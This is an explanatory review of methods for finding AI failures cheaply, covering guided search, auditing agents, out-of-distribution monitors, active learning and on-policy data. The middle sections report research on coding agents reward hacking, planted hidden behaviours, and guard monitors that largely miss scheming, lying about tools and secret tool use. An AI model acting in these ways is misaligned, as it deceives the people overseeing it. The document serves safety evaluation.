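In the hate-speech task, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

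At these rates, 100 hate-speech submissions would cost at most $13.70, or about 50 cents per error and $2 per error the classifier made with complete confidence. Finding one missed page by reading pages at random costs about $4,400, at 22 cents a page. The saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because the $13.70 leaves out pay for the people who verified the submissions. Workers also saw the classifier's verdict before submitting, so the 27% excludes any pages they looked at and rejected.

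Google's CATS4ML challenge, which ran until April 2021, applied the same idea to image classifiers. Participants searched Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures labelled mostly by machine, for pictures with a wrong label. They scored points when human raters disagreed with the average verdict of several models. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten people submitted 10,668 different picture-label pairs, with labels from a list of 23 that included "bird", "muffin" and "nurse".

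Checking the submissions took about 319,000 judgements. Nineteen raters judged whether each label fitted its picture, and 14 others reviewed most of the pairs again. Still, 38.5% of the pairs had no clear answer. For example, raters disagreed about whether a painting of a bird or a whole roast chicken counts as a "bird". Of the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer, 73% fooled at least one of six image models, and 710 (11%) fooled all six.

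That is about 450 judgements for each picture that fooled every model. Parrish and colleagues were also studying why people disagree, so a developer who only wanted to find errors could use fewer raters. But the ambiguity is still an obstacle, because nobody can confirm that a model made an error if people can't agree on the correct answer.

The most common reason for the hardest errors was visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird. Unusual depictions and misleading backgrounds were also common. These patterns are more useful to a developer than the individual pictures, because they show what other pictures to look for.

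Participants could choose which categories to work on, and birds made up 26% of the submissions while nurses made up 0.4%. This probably reflects how many bird pictures the collection contains and how easy they are to browse. It doesn't mean that the models were 60 times worse at birds. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* describes a later contest in which participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures, such as "person swimming with sharks in red water".

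### Guided search

In Beat the Machine, people have to think of the failures themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave an algorithm the job of choosing what to check, so that people only have to label the cases it picks. Their method has four steps:

1. Gather unlabelled cases and keep those to which the model confidently gives one important label, for example every photograph it calls "cat" with at least 65% confidence.
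2. Group these cases by their features and by the model's confidence, with a short description of each group.
3. Ask a person for the true label of one random case from every group.
4. Pick a group, ask for the label of another random case from it, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The fourth step uses a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing many machines has to choose between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better but have had few tries. In simplified form, the algorithm picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

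$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of labels from that group that revealed an error, $n_i$ is the number of labels from the group and $t$ is the total number of labels so far. The square root is large for groups that people have hardly checked.

Suppose ten labels from group A revealed three errors and two labels from group B revealed none. A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.58, so the algorithm tries B again. If four more labels from B reveal no errors, A scores 1.04 and B scores 0.96, so the algorithm returns to A. The full version also subtracts the cost of each label and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of cases.

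Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half. The groups included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The algorithm used few labels on white cats, which were in the training data, and kept choosing white chihuahuas until none were left. For the same number of labels, it did better than checking photographs at random, checking the least confident predictions or checking the photographs least like the training data.

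The labeling budget was 20% of the cases in the search. For 10,000 confident predictions, that means 2,000 labels, or $440 at 22 cents each. The labels would cost much more if each case needed a specialist instead of an ordinary annotator.

The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Some evidence from language models supports the first assumption. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied details of test problems, such as the name of the person in a question, and found that a small set of values accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. The second assumption is harder to check. For example, if the features record colour but not species, white dogs and white cats end up in the same group, and the method does no better than chance at finding errors on the dogs.

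*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies a related idea to safety tests of language models. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that produces five safe answers may still produce a harmful one later. The study ranked such prompts by their wording and similarity to other prompts. Checking the top 10% more thoroughly found 25.4% of the hidden failures in a Qwen model and 18.7% in a Gemma model, compared with an expected 10% for random checking. Most of the hidden failures in both models were still in lower-ranked prompts.

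People and algorithms can also search for blind spots together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that approximates the model's confident decisions with simple rules and asks workers to find counterexamples. Given the rule "white animals are cats", for instance, a worker would look for a white dog. A bandit algorithm chooses which rules to show. On three datasets, the method found confident errors more efficiently than earlier methods.

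### Learning from people who correct an agent

An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so a developer can't simply draw independent cases from a pool. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) instead collected judgements while an agent trained in a simulator acted in a different "real" world. They wanted to predict where the agent, which can't tell some situations apart, needs help.

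In the simplest version, an overseer watches the agent and accepts or rejects each action. One rejection is enough to mark a blind spot, but approvals are weaker evidence. If an overseer would object to the agent's action in 10% of the real situations that look the same to the agent, the overseer would still have about a 12% chance of approving 20 actions in a row. An algorithm therefore estimates how often blind spots receive approvals and how likely each situation is to be a blind spot. A classifier then learns to predict blind spots in situations that nobody judged, and the agent asks for help when the predicted risk is high.

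Constant monitoring takes a lot of human time, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried demonstrations. The overseer does the task, and the agent records where it would have acted differently. This is easier for the overseer but less informative, because two different actions can both be acceptable. A later review can determine which differences matter.

These options were tested in a version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which the player steers a bird between pipes. In the "real" game, the bird had to approach copper pipes at a low height, but the agent couldn't tell copper from steel. The table gives the results with an overseer who objected only to serious mistakes.

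| How the agent learned when to ask for help | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations with a later review | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations without a review | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking. Demonstrations with a review did no better than never asking. The overseer always flew low near copper pipes, and the review marked the early stages of those flights as safe for the agent too. As a result, the agent didn't ask for help and then flew too high.

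Corrections have a similar problem, because a good overseer steps in before the agent reaches real danger. In a second game, where the agent had to catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit, it had no labels for positions right beside a bad fruit and did poorly when it started there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues improved the results by estimating where the agent would have gone without the correction and marking those positions as dangerous too.

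All the overseers in these experiments were computer programs, and some experiments used 50,000 of their judgements. A person would respond late, get tired and sometimes be wrong. Paying people for 50,000 judgements on a simple game would cost $11,000, at 22 cents each.

### Language models as searchers

Language models can do much of this searching for less money. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) compared 168 people with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. Both started from errors that smaller text classifiers had made with high confidence, mostly after the text was slightly altered. For example, one classifier labelled a sad message as positive after "sad" was changed to "dejected".

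Each person or model first proposed a general explanation for an error, such as trouble with less common words. They then suggested another weakness the classifier might have and wrote new examples of both. Lippmann and colleagues retrained the classifiers on these examples and counted the confident errors that remained on altered test texts.

| Task | Fewer confident errors with people's examples | Fewer confident errors with GPT-3.5 Turbo's examples |
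|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | 44% | 28% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 19% | 24% |
| Deciding whether a sentence answers a question | 3% | 19% |
| Average | 22% | 23% |

The people cost an average of $1,072 and the model $46. The paper's introduction gives lower averages, but its detailed results support these figures. People did best at the task closest to everyday life and worst at the last task, which several of them had misunderstood. They occasionally had insights the model lacked. For example, one participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turns a date into a Bible reference.

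GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than current models, so the comparison probably understates what models can do now. It is also only an indirect measure of the search for blind spots, because a good set of examples might fix a known weakness without revealing a new one.

Newer tools let a language model run the whole test. In Petri, one of the most widely used, an auditor model receives a description of a behaviour and invents a scenario that might provoke it, including the user's messages and the results of any software tools. The target model responds, often over dozens of turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. A person has to write the description and check the results but doesn't have to write the scenarios.

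Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that audit results depend heavily on the information the auditor is given. They looked for reward hacking, where a coding agent gets around an impossible task instead of admitting it can't do it, and scored it from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, which other researchers had found makes tests more realistic, lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Giving it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour raised the average for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

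The transcripts came with a one-paragraph summary of the benchmark that had produced them, and the summary alone produced nearly the same increase. It seems to have given the auditor a better idea of what kind of task to invent. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the behaviour differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied. With only about 20 runs for each combination, some of the smaller differences may be noise. But the target model's score more than tripled while the model stayed the same, so a low score in such an audit is weak evidence that a model is safe.

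Auditors also have to find problems that nobody described to them. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this by training hidden behaviours into models and checking whether an auditing agent can identify them, and vague suspicions don't count. The test is easier than a real audit in one respect, because at least some of its instructions tell the agent that a behaviour has been planted. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a related tool for agents, which creates new tasks, runs them and groups the failures by cause.

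### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data rather than detecting errors, so a developer can use it to send unusual cases to a person without knowing in advance what might go wrong.

One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. It takes account of how much each feature normally varies and which features tend to vary together. For an input $x$, it is

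$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary.

Suppose the vehicles in a training set are on average 5 metres long and 2 metres tall, with standard deviations of 1 metre and 0.4 metres. Longer vehicles tend to be taller, with a correlation of 0.8. Now compare two new vehicles, both 6.5 metres long. One is 2.6 metres tall and the other 1.4 metres. Each measurement is 1.5 standard deviations from its average. With two features, the formula becomes

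$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2rz_1z_2 + z_2^2}{1-r^2}},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the numbers of standard deviations from the average and $r$ is the correlation. For the tall vehicle, $z_1 = z_2 = 1.5$ and the distance is 1.58. For the low one, $z_2 = -1.5$ and the distance is 4.74, three times as large. Neither its length nor its height is odd, but the combination is.

An ambulance built on a van's chassis is about as long and tall as the van, so this detector wouldn't flag it. The features have to include something that sets the ambulance apart, such as its lights.

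### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on conversations with language models, to see whether they could help a guard model, a separate classifier that flags unsafe content, catch kinds of failure missing from its training. Commercial guard models have trained on so much safety data that it's hard to find a failure that is new to them, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) from seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this set.

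They tried several detectors. One applied the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's internal activity at the end of a conversation. Another used perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is to a language model trained on the safe conversations. They added each detector's score to the guard model's own score and set the threshold so the system flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of bad conversations caught, for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

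| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tricks to get past safeguards) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed software tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secretly using tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
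| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, or to just under 46% with both detectors. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations in the last row. For the seven unseen kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 38% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both detectors. The guard model was therefore worse at catching unseen failures than the overall averages imply, and the detectors raised recall slightly more for those failures.

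Even the best combination missed nearly all of the failures involving software tools and insecure code. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations were safe, so the guard model learned to treat tool use as a sign of safety. Perplexity helped little with tools because it was averaged over the whole conversation, in which only a few words were unusual. Training five guard models and using their highest score didn't help either, because their outputs were too similar.

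Adding the detectors sometimes made up for using a much smaller guard model. With both detectors, a Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times larger with no detector. But the smallest Gemma guard model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 34.8% with both detectors, well below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter model alone.

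### False alarms and more varied data

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 10.9% with perplexity added instead.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the Mahalanobis false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Labelling 20 conversations in each of fifty languages would cost $1,300 at $1.30 each. But a person has to work out what the flagged conversations have in common and check that they are safe. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test whether a detector that has learned to accept Swahili gets worse at catching harm in that language.

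On a service with 100 million conversations a day, even the 1% false alarm rate on familiar conversations would produce up to a million false alarms daily. Paying people $1.30 to review each one would cost up to $1.3 million a day. A developer could set a stricter threshold or have another model review the alarms first, but would then miss more of the failures.

Feng and colleagues tested whether training a guard model on more kinds of failure would help it catch a kind it hadn't seen. They trained it on the original data and six of the seven kinds, then tested it on the seventh. On the Gemma 9B model, average recall on the kind left out was 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model, which is a bigger gain than the detectors gave.

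Some of the benefit, though, comes from similarities between the test sets, since two of them involve deception about software tools. To separate this from the effect of variety itself, Feng and colleagues also trained six guard models, each on one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If variety helps in its own right, one model trained on all six kinds should do better than six models trained on one each. The single model did better on scheming, catching 82% against 58%, and on secret tool use, catching 41% against 24%. The results for flattery were almost the same, and the single model did worse on jailbreaks, catching 61% against 69%.

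Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some unseen failures but not reliably. The comparison is slightly unfair to the single model, because six models have six chances to flag a conversation, though they can also raise more false alarms. For a developer deciding what to buy, the rise from 31% to 52% may matter more than its cause. But after training on all six other kinds of failure, the guard model caught only 2% of insecure code.

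### Failures outside the search

Each of these methods can find failures only among the inputs it can generate or observe. Guided search can't find white dogs if the pool of photographs contains none, and an overseer can't correct an agent's behavior in places the agent never visits. People and auditing models can invent inputs that aren't in any dataset, but they will miss failures on inputs they don't come up with.

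Out-of-distribution detectors have the advantage that they can run while people use the system, so they encounter situations that nobody imagined. But the failure may already have happened by the time a person reads the alert. Detectors also miss failures on inputs that look ordinary, such as the ambulance with a van's dimensions.

A search may therefore find nothing either because the system is safe or because the search covered the wrong places. Estimating how much a search missed requires a random sample from deployment, which none of these methods provides.

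## Which examples should people label?

A developer can get more coverage for the same money by choosing carefully which examples people label. The obvious method, labeling cases where the model is unsure, misses the ones it gets wrong with confidence. For systems that write answers or take actions, the developer also has to decide how to produce the examples, because a model that changes during training encounters situations that weren't in the old data.

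### Active learning

Active learning lets an algorithm choose which unlabelled examples people label next. Dasgupta, in *The Two Faces of Active Learning*, describes the setting it suits: unlabelled examples are easy to collect in huge numbers, but every label costs money. The usual loop has five steps:

1. People label a small random sample, and the developer trains a model on it.
2. The model makes a prediction for every example in the unlabelled pool.
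3. A selection rule picks a batch of examples from the pool.
4. People label the batch, and the developer retrains the model on all the labels so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples with the highest value of

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability that example $x$ has label $y$. If the model gives a comment a 50% chance of being harmful, the comment scores 0.5. If the model is 98% sure either way, it scores 0.02.

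Diversity sampling spreads the labels across the pool instead, for example by grouping similar examples into clusters and taking some from each.

Suppose a company wants to find the harmful comments in a pool of 1,000, and its first model has learned to identify them by rude words. The model therefore misses polite threats such as "I know which school your daughter goes to".

| Kind of comment | Number | Model's probability of harm | Uncertainty score |
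|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and harmless | 700 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Polite threats | 20 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Heated arguments | 180 | 30–70% | 0.30–0.50 |
| Crude insults | 100 | 97% | 0.03 |

If people can label only 100 comments, uncertainty sampling selects nothing but heated arguments. Those labels improve the model's predictions on rude comments but provide no evidence that its predictions on polite ones are wrong. If its confident predictions stay the same, the rule selects all 180 arguments and then all 100 insults before it reaches a polite comment, so the first 280 labels include no threats. On a live service, new arguments arrive every day, so the rule may never reach the polite comments.

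A random choice of 100 comments has an 88% chance of including at least one threat. Diversity sampling can do better or worse, depending on how the comments are clustered. If the threats form their own group, each of the four groups gets 25 labels and people see all 20 threats. If the threats are grouped with the other polite comments, each of the three groups gets about 33 labels. Polite comments then get only a third of the labels despite making up 72% of the pool, and the chance of finding a threat drops to 61%.

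*D-CALM* (2023) describes the same weakness in uncertainty sampling and notes that picking a large batch at once can make it worse. To address this, it clusters the data first, then chooses informative examples within each cluster.

Labels chosen selectively also can't support a Good-Turing estimate, which needs a random sample.

### Who uses active learning

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, mostly in universities. Of the 120 who had used some computational method to cope with a shortage of labels, 63 had used active learning. Among those who hadn't, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected it to take too much work to set up, 32% knew of no suitable tool, 25% had never heard of it, and only 14% doubted that it would cut costs.

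The respondents also described 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling. Uncertainty sampling was the most common rule for choosing examples, and 39% of the projects stopped when the budget ran out. Respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% said active learning had been effective.

The true rate of use is probably lower than 63 in 120, because Romberg and colleagues recruited respondents by emailing 601 people who had written papers on active learning. The survey also provides little evidence about chatbots, because most of the projects used small models such as BERT and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more.

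### When it beats random choice

Mussmann and Liang (2018) compared uncertainty sampling with random choice on 21 datasets and found that it saved the most labels where the final classifier made few errors. For a variant of the method, they proved that the saving is eventually inversely proportional to the final error rate, up to a constant factor. The method might therefore save about ten times as much for a classifier that ends up with 2% errors as for one that ends up with 20%. This is likely because a high error rate often means many ambiguous examples, like the roast chicken that raters couldn't agree to call a bird. Uncertainty sampling keeps requesting labels for these examples, which improve the model little.

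These savings refer to average error, and a model that misses every polite threat can still be 98% accurate.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, reports that active learning can match or do worse than random choice when there are very few initial labels, when batches are large or when the data distribution shifts. It also warns that the results of random sampling have differed by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so a study that runs its random baseline only once can report a gain that is due to luck. In *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026), active learning beat standard training in two comparisons but did slightly worse on average, and no selection rule was consistently best. Active learning on German TikTok data also gave no reliable gain over random choice.

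The results for language models are no more encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing examples for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The model repeatedly wrote several answers to each prompt, and an AI judge compared some pairs of them. One version chose these pairs at random. The other chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, and then the pairs with the largest difference in quality implied by the model.

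With the same number of labels, the active version had no consistent advantage, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. That delay might have been acceptable if the active version had needed fewer comparisons, which cost $1.30 each. A random selection of answers from the current model works well, Oh and colleagues suggest, because those answers are already informative.

Active selection did help when training was unstable. In one harmlessness test with the small Gemma-2B model, random selection lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left those scores unchanged. The experiments covered only one active selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

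Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, got better results with a rule that can catch confident errors. They assumed that a small model has already labelled every comparison and that the developer can pay people to replace some of those labels. Three stronger models also predict each label. If $p$ is the small model's probability for a label and $q$ is the average of the stronger models' probabilities, the expected error is

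$$s = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2.$$

A comment that the model is completely unsure about ($p = 0.5$) always scores 0.25. If the model assigns a polite threat a 2% chance of harm and the stronger models assign it 90%, the threat scores 0.86 and goes to the front of the queue. If the stronger models also assign it 2%, it scores 0.02 and stays at the back.

With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, this method achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement that true labels for all of them would have brought. A version of uncertainty sampling achieved 40 to 49%. These experiments used simulated people with synthetic preferences, so real people might be harder to predict.

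### Dividing labels by harm and by group

A developer can also decide in advance how many labels each group of cases should get. Suppose 99% of the questions to a pharmacy's chatbot are about deliveries and 1% are about overdoses, and a wrong answer about an overdose does 100 times as much harm. The developer can afford 1,000 labels.

Proportional sampling allocates labels by frequency, so deliveries get 990 and overdoses get 10. Risk-weighted sampling multiplies each frequency by the harm of an error. That gives $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$ for deliveries and $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ for overdoses, so the labels split almost evenly. To compare the results, suppose the error rate on each kind of question is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels.

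| | Proportional | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for deliveries | 990 | 497 |
| Labels for overdoses | 10 | 503 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | 35 | 45 |
| Wrong answers about overdoses | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Total harm (one wrong delivery answer = 1) | 348 | 89 |

Risk-weighting cuts the harm by about three-quarters but produces more wrong answers overall. A team that judged its chatbot by average accuracy would conclude that the new data had made it worse.

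Under the assumed error rate, harm is lowest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to (frequency × harm)$^{2/3}$ rather than to frequency × harm itself. At that split, one more label would help equally in either group. The two rules nearly agree here, but if an overdose error were 1,000 times as harmful, risk-weighting would give overdoses 910 labels and the best split would give them 824.

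The developer has to guess how harmful each error is, but a rough guess can be good enough. If an overdose error is actually only 10 times as harmful, the risk-weighted split still leads to less harm than the proportional one (49 versus 63).

As with other rare cases, finding the overdose questions costs more than labelling them. Someone has to read about 50,300 randomly chosen questions to find 503 of them, which costs $11,000 at 22 cents per question, while the 1,000 labels cost $1,300.

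Ding and colleagues studied a similar choice between groups of people whose preferences a model should learn. In their method, the value of asking a person is roughly the expected error of the AI label, multiplied by that person's weight and by $(U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$. $U$ measures the accuracy of the person's labels so far, from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses $\rho$. With $\rho = 1$, the last factor has no effect. With $\rho = -5$, it is about 1.6 times as large for someone at 0.75 as for someone at 0.85.

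With $\rho = 1$, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people gave that group more than a third of the labels. The accuracy of their labels rose by 9 to 10 points, but the average accuracy across everyone fell. Doubling the weights with $\rho = -5$ was a gentler compromise. The favoured group gained about 4 points and the overall average fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points, both compared with equal weights.

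These choices hardly affected the trained models, though. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, the models' scores for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points. Correcting a group's wrong labels makes its data more accurate by definition, but it may barely change a model that learns from everyone's data.

### Labelling the situations a learner reaches

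A fixed pool of examples may lack the situations that an agent reaches through its own mistakes. For example, a good driver stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving rarely show how to get back into it.

Suppose a driving model makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on familiar road. If it always recovers, a 100-step drive contains 0.1 bad steps on average. If every step after the first mistake is also bad, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples that number, to about 19, because there are more chances to go wrong and more steps left after a mistake.

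Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published the standard remedy in 2011, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. An expert does the task, and a model learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The model does the task, possibly sharing control with the expert, and a program records every situation it reaches.
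3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the right action.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the model on everything and returns to step 2.

If the model drifts towards the kerb, the expert now supplies examples of steering back. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that each new model learns from every attempt so far, whereas most reinforcement learning uses only fresh data.

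Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both. It was also competitive at recognising handwriting. A human expert supplied the labels for Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program supplied those for Super Mario Bros., so of the two games, only Super Tux Kart took human time to label.

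DAgger avoids labeling situations the agent never reaches. However, a person has to judge the right action from a recording, which is harder than driving, and letting a half-trained model drive a real car is dangerous. DAgger also does little about events that are rare in the world. If one scene in 10,000 contains an ambulance, the model's own drives will contain few ambulances too.

### The coverage coefficient

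Language models have the same problem when people compare answers from one version of a model and the developer uses the comparisons to train another. Theorists measure the mismatch with the coverage coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is how often the target policy (the behaviour the developer wants) gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mu(y \mid x)$ is how often the process that produced the data gives it. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes covering one particular policy from covering every possible policy, which is far more demanding.

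If the target policy gives an answer 20% of the time and the data source gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 200. To get ten examples of that answer, a developer needs about 10,000 samples for the prompt from the data source, compared with about 50 from the target policy.

If the data source never gives the answer, the ratio is infinite. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that a developer then can't reliably improve a policy from fixed data without further assumptions. For example, suppose the data contain only answer A, worth 0, and that people would value an unseen answer B at either $+1$ or $-1$. The data are the same in both cases, so any given training method produces the same model either way. If that model gives answer B with probability $q$, it falls short of the best choice by $1-q$ when B is good and by $q$ when B is bad.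 One of these losses is at least one half, however many labels the developer buys for A.

Assuming that similar answers deserve similar scores can solve the problem. A reward model may then be able to score answer B correctly if B shares its important features with answers in the data. In practice, some assumption of this kind is necessary because most long answers never appear twice.

Another approach is to keep the trained model close to the model that wrote the data. Developers often subtract a penalty, called a KL penalty, that grows as the two diverge. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under this penalty satisfies

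$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \le e^{\eta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. If the original model wrote the data, $C$ can't be infinite. But the penalty achieves this by ruling out any answer the original model never gives, even a very good one. The limit can also be extremely loose, since $e^{10}$ is already about 22,000.

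### Collecting comparisons as the model improves

With on-policy data, people compare answers from the current model, and the developer collects a new batch after each update. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this helps. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the model closer to the target policy. The new model then gives the target's answers more often, so the next batch is more informative.

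To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target policy, a method that uses only the original model's answers needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. On-policy DPO needs on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the original model, and $C$ is now a version of the coverage coefficient based on the features of answers. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give 1,000,000 and about 39,000. The real numbers could be very different, because the formulas leave out large constants.

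The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a score and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.
- The model belongs to a simple family that adjusts the original probabilities using a weighted sum of fixed features, and some member of the family matches the target exactly.
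- The target's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.
- The feedback follows the true preferences, which AI judges and tired annotators may not.
- Every batch is larger than a threshold that grows with $C$.

Because of the last assumption, on-policy collection doesn't remove the problem of zeros. If the original model never gives a good answer, the first batch won't contain it, and nothing in training makes it more likely. Kim and colleagues also propose taking half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features as widely as possible. In theory, this removes the dependence on $C$ and the method needs only two rounds, but computing the distribution requires a calculation for every possible prompt.

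In their experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32% against GPT-4 Turbo. This rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds of on-policy DPO, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. In a summarisation test, results kept improving over five rounds of on-policy training, while results from training on the first round's data soon levelled off and then got worse.

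In the summarisation test, the on-policy version got a fresh set of comparisons in every round and used five times as many labels, so the test doesn't show that on-policy data is more useful per label. A reward model supplied the labels cheaply. People would need time to label each round, although more than half of the active-learning users in Romberg and colleagues' survey said they would wait a day between rounds.

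### Asking for help

A system can also ask for labels while in use, by passing unfamiliar situations to a person. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that this is more practical than constant supervision, because one person could oversee many systems. If the person is slow or unavailable, the system can either do nothing or fall back on a safe action.

When mistakes are permanent, an agent can't rely on trial and error instead of asking for help. Plaut gives an example with two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. The agent can't try either action without risking the low reward forever, but it can ask a mentor which to choose. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can eventually do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one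 situation carries over to similar ones, and that it can measure similarity perfectly.

Recognising unfamiliar situations is harder in practice. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It collected the coin about 95% of the time, but when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor to take over for the rest of a level. Several elaborate out-of-distribution detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were to ask when the agent's most likely action had a low probability and to ask at random moments during the level. Asking at random moments worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, but that would be too late if reaching the wall did any harm.

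A language model's confidence is a more useful signal. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a chat model gave its chosen answer was a poor estimate of its chance of being right. However, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models. A developer could therefore use some labelled examples to set a confidence threshold, then send the answers that fall below it to people.

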